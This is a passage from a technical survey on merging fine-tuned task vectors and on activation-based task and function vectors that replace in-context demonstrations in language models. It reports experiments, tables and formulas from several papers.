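| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 0.5B, all weights trained | Llama 8B |
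|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | – | – |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – | – |

The code and instruction differences appear in both model families and with full fine-tuning, so they don't come from the adapters' low-rank form. But the same two merges can differ greatly on one type of prompt and hardly at all on another. The result for mathematics also depends on dividing the interaction by the distance from the base model. On those prompts, the absolute interaction was more than twice as large for code with safety, but that merged model was also more than twice as far from the base model.

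To test whether such differences are predictable, Zhu and colleagues added summarisation and English-to-French translation. Before training the new adapters, they predicted that each would interfere more when paired with safety or instructions than with mathematics. All eight comparisons matched the predictions when averaged over six types of prompt.

The eight comparisons reuse the same adapters, so they are not eight independent successes. The design allows only 12 ways to reassign the task labels, so the lowest p-value the test could produce was 1/12, or 0.083. The order was also less reliable within some prompt types. It was right in all eight comparisons on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but in only four on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

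The least additive merges combined two vectors for the same task, trained with different seeds. Their ratio averaged 9.3% for code vectors on code prompts, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% when random directions of the same length were added to a code vector. Zhu and colleagues had expected two versions of the same task to combine almost perfectly. Adding two similar vectors moves the model about twice as far in one direction, where its response may level off. If each vector alone raised the correct token's lead from 0 to 3, the predicted lead for the merge would be 6, but the real lead might be only 4. The merged model would still strongly favour the correct token, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the merge caused damage.

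The measurement has other limits. Three seeds can show that a difference has a consistent direction but not much more, and the largest model has only 8 billion weights. The ratio covers only the first token of each answer. In a separate test over whole reference answers to public prompts, the difference was 3.7 points for code, and mathematics also showed a small difference of 1.9 points. The results also depend on defining "no interaction" as the sum of logits, and other definitions could give different numbers. This definition works only for plain addition. When Zhu and colleagues merged with TIES, the merged model moved a shorter distance from the base model than the prediction assumed, which inflated the measured interaction.

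### How a prompt template can hide interference

The adapters were trained on examples in the Alpaca template, a fixed wording that introduces an instruction and marks where the response begins. Zhu and colleagues tested the merged 1.5-billion-parameter models on 60 public coding prompts. The difference between code with safety and code with mathematics was 6.9 points on the plain prompts, 0.3 points in the Alpaca template, and 12.5 points in Qwen's own chat template, which was not used in training. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the chat template would also shrink the difference. Since it did not, the shrinkage seems to come from the format used in training rather than from templates in general.

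*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) traces the effect to the ratio's denominator, the merged model's distance from the base model. Familiar wording triggers what the adapters learned, which increases this distance. Two other phrasings of the training format made it 11 to 35 times larger. If the interaction stayed at 0.01 while the distance grew from 0.05 to 0.5, the ratio would fall from 20% to 2% without any reduction in interference. With six merged tasks instead of two, however, Zhu found that the absolute interaction was 111 times larger in the template while the distance barely changed, so the template raised the ratio.

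Developers usually test merged models with formatted prompts. If those prompts use the adapters' own training template, two merges can look equally additive even though they behave differently on other prompts. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing with plain prompts of the kinds users will send, and comparing each merge with another that shares one of its vectors. If a product always adds the training template, though, results from formatted prompts may be more relevant.

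Tests that ran the merged models' code were inconclusive. On one set of programming problems, the interaction, measured in the share of problems solved, was 4.1 points larger for code with safety, but the 95% interval (−2.4 to 12.6) included zero. On another set, the difference was close to zero.

Zhu's follow-up work casts more doubt on the ratio as a warning of failure. It measures the same kind of interaction inside the model, from the hidden states $h$ of the base, the two single-vector models and the merge:

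$$I=h_{AB}-h_A-h_B+h_0$$

Zhu subtracted the interaction $I$ from the merged model's hidden state as the model ran, leaving only the sum of the two separate effects. This repaired none of the damage in merges that had lost their abilities, so the damage came from the vectors' separate effects, not their interaction. A merge can fail even when these effects add perfectly, as with the satellite vector that changed the scores for cars. Two existing measures based on hidden states ranked merging methods correctly in these cases, while the output ratio differed little between them.

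### Does cosine similarity predict interference?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that people can't choose which models to merge by checking whether their vectors are perpendicular, without running the models. Zhu and colleagues tried several summaries of the weights, including cosine similarity, the rate of sign conflicts and the overlap between singular vectors, but these failed to predict interference in new pairs. In the smallest Qwen model, vectors for the same task weren't detectably closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, but the difference between the two code merges was as large as in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

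*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for merging adapters trained on separate areas of knowledge, such as art and history, for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The first was plain averaging, and the second averaged the adapters' directions separately from their lengths. If overlapping directions caused interference, the second rule should have had an advantage, but the two gave almost identical accuracy. Cosine similarity predicted when the rules would agree, as expected for vectors that already point the same way, but only weakly predicted how well the merged model performed. The test was not very sensitive, however, because accuracy on the merged knowledge questions was only about 0.5% with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral.

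Another reason cosine fails to predict interference is that it gives one number for each pair of vectors, while the measured interference changes with the prompt. Even in the linear approximation, the effect of task 2's vector on task 1 depends on $\tau_2^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ for task 1's inputs $x$, and the cosine between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ contains no information about those inputs.

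Orthogonality may still be a useful training goal. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a single condition is sufficient for both disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors. It also reports that adding a term to fine-tuning that encourages orthogonality consistently improves several task arithmetic methods. This is consistent with the negative results, because two vectors can be orthogonal for other reasons, as the two-weight network shows.

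## Task vectors read from activations during in-context learning

An activation task vector can be computed from a prompt alone, without the fine-tuning run that a weight-difference vector requires for each task. Whether such a vector exists depends on how a model uses its demonstrations. Given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a model could reach "small" by comparing "big" with each demonstration, or it could first form a representation of the rule "give the opposite" and then apply it to "big". In the second case, copying that representation into the prompt "big →", without demonstrations, should still produce "small".

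### Saving the hidden state at the last arrow

Hendel and colleagues tested this with the procedure from the English-French example. For antonyms, this means running the model on "hot → cold, up → down, plum →" and saving the hidden state at the last arrow after a middle layer $L$. The model is then run on "big →", with the saved state replacing the arrow's state after layer $L$. If the saved state carries the rule, the next word should be "small".

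The first run uses the unrelated word "plum" as a dummy query because the last arrow can draw information from every earlier token. If it used the real query, "big", the saved state might already contain the answer. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query and blocking the arrow's attention to it, but this worked poorly. The second run contains no demonstrations, so everything the later layers receive about the task comes from the saved state.

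To choose $L$, they tested different layers on a development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar middle layer in all seven models, although the models have between 28 and 60 layers. In earlier layers, the state at the arrow presumably doesn't yet contain enough information from the demonstrations, and in later ones, too few layers remain to apply the rule. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) makes the procedure more thorough by collecting the state from 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each and searching for the best layer separately for each task.

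Hendel and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on 18 tasks with one-token answers. The tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. Across the models, injecting the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while the same query without the vector or demonstrations reached only 10 to 20%. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA 7B.

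| Task (LLaMA 7B) | Query alone | Query with vector | Query with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 33% | 74% | 70% |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 3% | 94% | 88% |
| Last item in a list | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 28% | 82% | 80% |
| Spanish to English | 21% | 68% | 92% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 13% | 76% | 84% |

The vector sometimes scores higher than the demonstrations, but differences of a few points could be chance. Most of the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test items per task. The 40-point loss on uppercase letters is too large to be chance, and it is odd for such a simple task. LLaMA 13B loses only 6 points on the same task.

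### When the vector contradicts the demonstrations

In ordinary prompting, the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations, so they might not rely on the state at the arrow. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model demonstrations of one task and injecting the vector for another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter and the vector was for uppercase, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Without the injection, it followed the demonstrations in more than 90% of cases.

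In a third pair, the demonstrations showed picking the last item in a list, and the injected vector was for picking the first. The model then picked the first item 78% of the time. This result is weaker evidence, because the LLaMA models pick the first item 77 to 96% of the time without demonstrations. Overwriting the state at the arrow also erases whatever the model had collected there about the demonstrated task, so the model could have picked the first item by default. A default can't explain the results for the other two pairs, since LLaMA 7B never produces the uppercase letter or the "-ing" form without demonstrations.

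So in these tasks, the later layers mostly use the state at the arrow and don't reconstruct the task from the demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show how the model forms that state, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the state is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

### Building a function vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar method. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to the hidden state of a new prompt with no demonstrations. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last token, since only attention heads move information between tokens.

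They first ran the model on correct prompts for a task $t$ and recorded the average output $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$ of each head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, giving prompts like "hot → down, up → cold, big →", in which the rule is no longer visible. While the model processed a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

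$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j})=f(\tilde p\mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^t_{\ell j})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. Suppose a model gives "small" a probability of 5% on the shuffled prompt and 9% after the replacement. The head's score on that prompt is then 0.04. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over prompts and tasks and kept the set $\mathcal A$ of the best heads. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

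$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^t_{\ell j}$$

The heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads, most of them in the early-middle layers. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, such as "cold" and "down". Papers differ on how many heads to use. Todd and colleagues report using 20 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses 100 for the same model and 100 for each of three Llama 3 models.

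To use the vector, they added it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The next table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-French translation. It includes only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the model also answers all of them correctly with the vector.

| Model and intervention | Shuffled demonstrations | No demonstrations |
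|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average hidden state added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B), no vector | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B), function vector added | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no vector | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B), function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

Shuffled prompts are an easier test than prompts without demonstrations because they still show what kind of answer to give, such as a French word or a capital city, even though their answers no longer match the queries. The average hidden state does well on shuffled prompts but almost fails without demonstrations. The function vector works in both settings, although GPT-J still loses more than 40% of its ordinary performance without demonstrations. On 34 further tasks, the figures without demonstrations are lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and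 74.2% for Llama 2.

The vector also works in prompts very different from the ones it came from. Across 20 other prompt formats without demonstrations, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely between formats. Todd and colleagues also tested it in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. With the English-French vector, it completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". In these tests they added the vector at every generated token as well as at the end of the prompt, a stronger intervention than a single injection.

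Adding the vector in the late layers has much less effect, which suggests that the vector depends on computation in the layers after the one where it is added. If it directly raised the probability of the right words, adding it late should still work.

### Adding and subtracting function vectors

Ilharco and colleagues estimated missing weight-difference vectors by analogy, and Todd and colleagues tried the same arithmetic on activations. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last (France), and a third is to name the first country's capital (Rome). The vector for naming the last country's capital (Paris) should then be

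$$v_{\text{last-capital}}=v_{\text{last-copy}}+v_{\text{first-capital}}-v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

They composed eight "last item" vectors this way and tested them on GPT-J, this time counting all queries.

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten demonstrations | Its own function vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise its first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
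| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector beats the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks and beats ordinary prompting on three. One possible reason for the result on capitals is that GPT-J is poor at the combined task, so prompts for it may give a weaker signal than prompts for the three simpler tasks.

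Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one part of the task selects a word and the other transforms it, because the model may use separate mechanisms for each. But all eight tasks have that form, and the composed vector gets less than 30% on half of them. The vectors themselves don't show in advance which tasks the arithmetic will work on.

### How the two procedures differ

The first procedure takes the whole hidden state at the arrow after layer $L$ from one prompt. A function vector contains only the outputs of selected heads, which can come from different layers, averaged over many prompts. Hendel and colleagues also overwrite the state at the arrow with their vector, while Todd and colleagues add theirs to it. The average hidden state in Todd and colleagues' table therefore does not test Hendel and colleagues' method, even though both use hidden states.

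Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, ran both procedures on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks with five models. The saved hidden state averaged 75.8%, the function vector 48.2% and fifteen demonstrations 90.8%. The function vector did worse than the saved hidden state in every model, including GPT-J, for which Todd and colleagues had built theirs. Selecting heads helps identify which parts of the model carry the task, but overwriting the whole hidden state is a better substitute for demonstrations.

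### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the main explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying. But copying alone wouldn't produce "small" from "hot → cold, up → down, big →", because "small" isn't in the prompt.

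In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token it should copy. To find function-vector heads, they used Todd and colleagues' score. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

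Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over the whole set of tasks, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy, as earlier studies had found. But when they spared induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell about as much as it did from disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

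The disagreement with the 2022 study is partly due to the two studies measuring different things. The 2022 study compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. On that measure, induction heads matter more in models with over 345 million weights, though the difference shrinks as models grow.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on answers in prompts with demonstrations, which is close to what the final test measures, but selected induction heads using random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which rules out simple overfitting but does not remove this advantage.

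Checkpoints from the training of seven Pythia models suggest that induction heads and function-vector heads are related. Induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behave like induction heads, but none change in the other direction. Accuracy with demonstrations begins to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads are strong. Induction heads may therefore matter early in training, even if a large, fully trained model can do these tasks almost as well without them.

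### Learning which heads to replace

Function vectors use one set of attention heads for all tasks and add their outputs at full strength. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*) replaced the outputs of randomly chosen heads with outputs from a ten-demonstration prompt, and found that accuracy depended heavily on which heads they chose. Their method, SITE, therefore learns a selection of heads for each task.

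SITE first averages every head's output at the last token over 50 prompts with ten demonstrations each. If $o$ is a head's output on a new prompt without demonstrations and $t$ is its stored average, SITE replaces $o$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,t$$

Each head has its own $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ the head works as usual, and at $\alpha=1$ the stored average completely replaces its output. Every $\alpha$ starts at 0.5 and is trained for 400 steps on labelled examples, while the model and the stored averages stay fixed. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so SITE trains 1,024 numbers. It injects only once, at the last token of the prompt, but this still influences longer answers because the model reuses its intermediate results for that token when generating every later word.

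The next table compares SITE with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The 57 short tasks come from Todd and colleagues' collection, ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and MMLU-Pro contains difficult exam questions.

| Method | Short tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 9.9% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
| Function vector | 33.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Hidden state at the arrow | 59.1% | 33.2% | 31.6% |
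| Ten demonstrations | 76.8% | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| LoRA adapter | 86.8% | 45.8% | 41.0% |
| SITE | 90.0% | 47.3% | 38.8% |

ANLI has three labels, so random guessing gives about 33% accuracy. With no demonstrations the model gets 0%, presumably because it doesn't answer with one of the expected labels. With the saved hidden state it gets 33.2%, so the vector may encode which labels to use but little about how to choose between them.

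SITE does better than a prompt with ten demonstrations on all three benchmarks. On the short tasks, its lead ranged from 10.2 to 14.3 points across the 12 models that Park and colleagues tested. However, SITE learns from a whole training set, while the prompt contains only ten examples. LoRA is a fairer comparison because it also trains on labelled data. SITE does better than LoRA on the short tasks, slightly better on ANLI and worse on MMLU-Pro, and it trains about 3,300 times fewer parameters.

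The method works nearly as well without averaging over many prompts. Using stored outputs from one prompt instead of 50 lowers the average score over these benchmarks and Big-Bench Hard only from 58.5% to 57.5%. The choice of where to inject the outputs matters much more. Similar tasks have similar learned selections, while those for dissimilar tasks differ, which helps explain why one fixed set of heads does worse.

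### Matching the effect of demonstrations

SITE needs labelled examples to learn its selection. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, from May 2026, proposes a criterion that needs no labels for the queries. If a vector is meant to replace the demonstrations $Z$, the model should give each possible answer the same probability with the vector as with the demonstrations. The measure of how far it falls short is

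$$d_{\text{NTP}}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot\,|\,x,Z)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\Big]$$

where $P_{\text{icl}}$ comes from the run with demonstrations and $P_{\text{tv}}$ from the run with the vector. Suppose that for a film review, the demonstrations lead the model to give "positive" 90% and "negative" 10%, while the vector gives 60% and 40%. The answer is the same, so accuracy doesn't register a difference, but the divergence is 0.23.

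The paper tested four kinds of vector on four text-classification benchmarks and two models, with 20 random draws of demonstrations. Lower divergence went with higher accuracy in every case, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. But under this criterion, ordinary prompting is the ideal, so a vector that corrected prompting's mistakes, as SITE seems to do, would score worse.

The paper then uses the criterion to design a new vector. Let $h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ be the final hidden state for query $x$ alone and $h_{\text{icl}}(x)$ the same state with demonstrations in the prompt. The method, Linear Task Vector, fits a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between them from a set of unlabelled queries:

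$$\min_W\;\sum_j\big\|W h_{\text{zs}}(x_j)-\big(h_{\text{icl}}(x_j)-h_{\text{zs}}(x_j)\big)\big\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution and needs no iterative training. For a new query, the method adds $Wh_{\text{zs}}(x)$ to the final hidden state. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, it improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task vectors. Vectors from a larger model also improved a smaller model's accuracy by 6.4%.

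The vector now depends on the query, so the matrix $W$ represents the task. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $W$ has 16.8 million entries, many more than a function vector. Because the method adds its correction after the last layer, the correction can't trigger further computation the way a function vector seems to. The correction estimates how demonstrations would have changed the output, which is enough for choosing among a few labels but shows little about how the model carries out the task.

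### Replacing demonstrations with two trained vectors

In October 2026, Ding and colleagues introduced STAVE, which trains two vectors on labelled examples instead of extracting them from demonstrations. It adds the vectors to the input, before the first layer. The readout vector goes to the last token of the prompt and to any words that introduce the answer. The context vector goes to the other tokens, except a few special ones. In "big →", the arrow would get the readout vector and "big" the context vector. If a vector $w$ covers $N$ tokens, each receives $w/\sqrt N$, so a long prompt doesn't increase the total size of the change.

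These vectors condition the model as soft prompts do, but they change existing tokens, so the prompt stays the same length. Training uses each example twice, once with demonstrations in the prompt and once without, which Ding and colleagues found makes the vectors more robust. In tests on three text models, vectors trained only without demonstrations lost up to 4.3 points when the prompt contained one, and vectors trained only with a demonstration lost up to 25.4 points when it was missing. Vectors trained both ways stayed within half a point.

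On the 18 tasks from 2023, average accuracy over five models is 91.5% for STAVE, 91.0% for SITE and 90.8% for prompting with fifteen demonstrations. These differences are too small to matter much, but STAVE stores only 8,192 numbers for LLaMA 7B and needs no search over layers or heads. LoRA averages 77.7%, below the 86.8% for prompting with five demonstrations, but it had at most 256 training examples per task, which may have been too few.

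Ding and colleagues tested what each vector contributes by switching them off one at a time in Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images. With neither vector, the right first word often ranks highest among the possible answers, but the model almost never produces it because a non-answer token scores higher. The context vector alone makes the right word rank first among the answers more often but rarely changes what the model writes. The readout vector alone gets the model to answer, and the two together work best. Most of the readout vector's effect on the final token is the same for every question, while the context vector's effect becomes specific to the question from the middle layers on. The readout vector therefore seems to set the form of the answer, and the context vector seems to help the model choose the answer.

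The vectors divide the work this way only when they train together. In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues trained each vector without the other. On questions about images, Idefics2 scored 71.8% with a readout vector, 72.8% with a context vector and 73.5% with both, compared with 47.6% with neither. Either vector alone can therefore produce most of the improvement. On the 18 text tasks, though, using one vector for all the tokens lowered scores far more. STAVE scored 27.5 points higher than this single vector in the third of cases where the two groups of tokens needed the most similar changes, and 43.7 points higher in the third where they needed the least similar ones.

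### Computing costs, access and narrow tests

Replacing demonstrations is useful in practice because the model otherwise has to process them again for every query. With 32 demonstrations that include images, Idefics2 takes 5.9 seconds to produce its first token and uses 68.7 GiB of memory. When STAVE replaces the demonstrations, the model takes 0.1 seconds and uses 16.5 GiB, the same as with no demonstrations. Text demonstrations are much shorter, so replacing them would save less.

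Preparing a task vector also takes computation. Scoring heads for a function vector requires a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt, which is 448 runs per prompt in GPT-J and 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. Hendel and colleagues' procedure has to test the layers, and Park and colleagues' survey of adaptation methods notes that vectors taken from demonstrations generally require a search for an injection point in each task. SITE and STAVE replace the search with training, which requires labelled data and backpropagation through the whole model. All of these methods also need access to the model's internals.

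Most of the evidence comes from tasks with very short answers. Hendel and colleagues used single tokens, Todd and colleagues checked only five generated tokens in their sentence tests, and Linear Task Vector was tested on classification and regression. SITE was tested beyond such tasks, on exam questions and Big-Bench Hard, but those are the benchmarks where it trails LoRA. Hendel and colleagues warn that a more complex task, such as a multi-step arithmetic problem, may need more than one vector.

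## What activation task vectors encode and which tasks they cannot carry

Whether a task needs more than one vector depends on what a vector contains, which injection experiments alone don't show. Researchers have developed two explanations in enough mathematical detail to test. One treats the vector as a single demonstration blended from all those in the prompt. The other treats it as a record of how probable each familiar task is, given the prompt so far.

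### A single demonstration blended from many

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* bases its linear combination conjecture on linear transformers, simplified models that don't normalize attention weights to add up to 1. These models learn to solve random regression problems from examples. Each task is a hidden matrix $W$, and each demonstration consists of an input $x_i$, an empty token in place of the arrow, and the output $y_i=Wx_i$. The matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and outputs as columns.

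The paper derives the form the model's weights can take where the training gradient is zero, as it is at a minimum of the loss. In these solutions, the first layer joins each input to its output and fills each arrow token with a weighted sum of all the demonstrations. Apart from constants, the arrow token then holds the pair $(X\beta,\,Y\beta)$, where $\beta$ contains the coefficients of the sum. This pair has the same form as a demonstration, so injecting it gives the model one example to learn from. The theory doesn't prove that training reaches such a solution, but the weights of trained linear models match the predicted pattern, and the vector performs about as well as one real demonstration.

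A layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. Starting from $W=0$, the gradient of $\tfrac12\sum_i\|y_i-Wx_i\|^2$ is $-\sum_iy_ix_i^\top$, so one step gives an estimate proportional to $YX^\top$. If the blended demonstration is the only one, the estimate becomes

$$W'=Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one. For any query $x$, it gives $W'x=(X\beta\cdot x)\,Y\beta$, which is always a multiple of the same vector $Y\beta$.

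The paper finds similar patterns in a pretrained language model. At layer 10, each answer draws mainly on its own demonstration. At layer 12, the last arrow draws on all the answers, and injecting the vector works best at layer 13. Changing a single demonstration alters the vector more when that demonstration comes late in the prompt, as the theory predicts for models that process text from left to right.

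In the linear models, though, the blend is not needed for ordinary prompting, since prompts with arrow tokens produce no better predictions than prompts without them. The blend helps only when training deletes tokens at random, because it then serves as a backup copy of demonstrations the model may lose.

In LLaMA 13B, the vector's performance also matches that of a single demonstration less closely. On factual knowledge, a vector taken from ten demonstrations scores 68.8% and one real demonstration scores 69.5%, but on grammar tasks the vector scores 85.2% and the demonstration 56.2%. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, since a blend of ten examples may well be more useful than a typical single one. But the vector resembles one demonstration more in its form than in how well it performs.

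### Tasks that run in both directions

The rank-one formula predicts that a vector will fail on what the paper calls bijection tasks, which combine a mapping with its inverse. For example, the answer to "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". These tasks require the same matrix to send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$.

Suppose a rank-one matrix $W'=uv^\top$ maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$. Then $y=(v\cdot x)\,u$ and $x=(v\cdot y)\,u$, so both vectors lie on the line through $u$, and $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice must return $x$, so $c^2=1$. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap $x$ and $y$ only if $y=x$ or $y=-x$. For example, it can't swap $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, even though they lie on the same line.

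For $x=(1,0)$ and $y=(0,1)$, two separate demonstrations, one in each direction, give

$$YX^\top=yx^\top+xy^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two vectors correctly. An equal blend of the demonstrations has input $(1,1)$ and output $(1,1)$, so every entry of the resulting matrix is 1. It sends both $x$ and $y$ to $(1,1)$, halfway between the right answer and the wrong one.

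The paper tested such tasks on LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations. The table shows most of the results.

| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, reverse | Vector, both directions mixed | Ordinary prompt, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
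| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Antonyms | 83% | – | 73% | 83% |
| Copying | – | – | 98% | 100% |

The vector does well when the prompt uses only one direction, but much worse when it mixes both. With letters, it usually produces the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The two exceptions fit the theory, since copying is $y=x$ and the paper treats antonyms as $y=-x$. Ordinary prompting is also weak on some two-way tasks, including French and the past tense, so the strongest evidence comes from the letters and the "-ing" forms.

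Taken literally, however, the formula also rules out tasks that the vector can carry. A rank-one matrix maps every English word to a multiple of one output vector, so it couldn't translate different words into different French words, yet the model translates 84% of them correctly with the injected vector. The later layers of a real model must therefore do more than apply $W'$, presumably by using information about French learned in training. The failure on two-way tasks is a solid finding, but it doesn't establish that rank is the cause.

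If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should help more. The paper tested this by placing a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt with real demonstrations. With four demonstrations, LLaMA 13B scored 67.2% on the two-way tasks without any vectors, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 72.5% with vectors at all five arrows. Across prompts with one to four demonstrations, vectors at every arrow scored 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than a single vector, a difference similar in size to the spread between repeated trials. Adding all five vectors to the four-demonstration prompt improved accuracy about as much as adding the fourth demonstration had.

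### What each demonstration contributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested directly whether a function vector is a sum over demonstrations. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only the query and one demonstration, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration. They then looked for weights $w_i$ that best reproduce the vector from the full prompt:

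$$v\approx\sum_iw_iv_i$$

They fitted one weight for each position in the prompt and used the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. In their main results, on Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector. Injecting the sum also recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy. The same pattern held in other Gemma and Llama models with up to ten demonstrations, and in a small test with twenty.

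The sum fits the linear combination conjecture, but the model's weighting of the demonstrations does not fit the linear theory behind that conjecture. In the prediction $YX^\top x$, demonstration $i$ is weighted by $x_i\cdot x$, the similarity between its input and the query. Wang and colleagues found that the heads behind function vectors instead give more weight to demonstrations that make the task clear. In a prompt about the past tense, for example, "go → went" makes the task clearer than "cut → cut", which could also come from a copying task.

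To test this, they built prompts in which about two-thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. In past-tense prompts with three clear demonstrations out of ten, the clear ones received 32% of the attention given to demonstrations when each was processed in isolation. The share rose to 61% when later demonstrations could use information from earlier ones, as they normally do. On ordinary prompts, access to earlier demonstrations mainly reduced a bias toward recent ones.

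Wang and colleagues then tested whether this exchange improves the vector more by changing where the heads attend or by changing the information they collect from each demonstration. They took each part from either the normal model or the version with isolated demonstrations, and measured the injection accuracy of all four combinations. Changing where the heads attend usually helped more, and more consistently. In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations with unrelated ones also disturbed the preference for clear examples more than replacing the query did. The exception was capitalisation, where replacing the query had the larger effect.

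### A mixture weighted by probability

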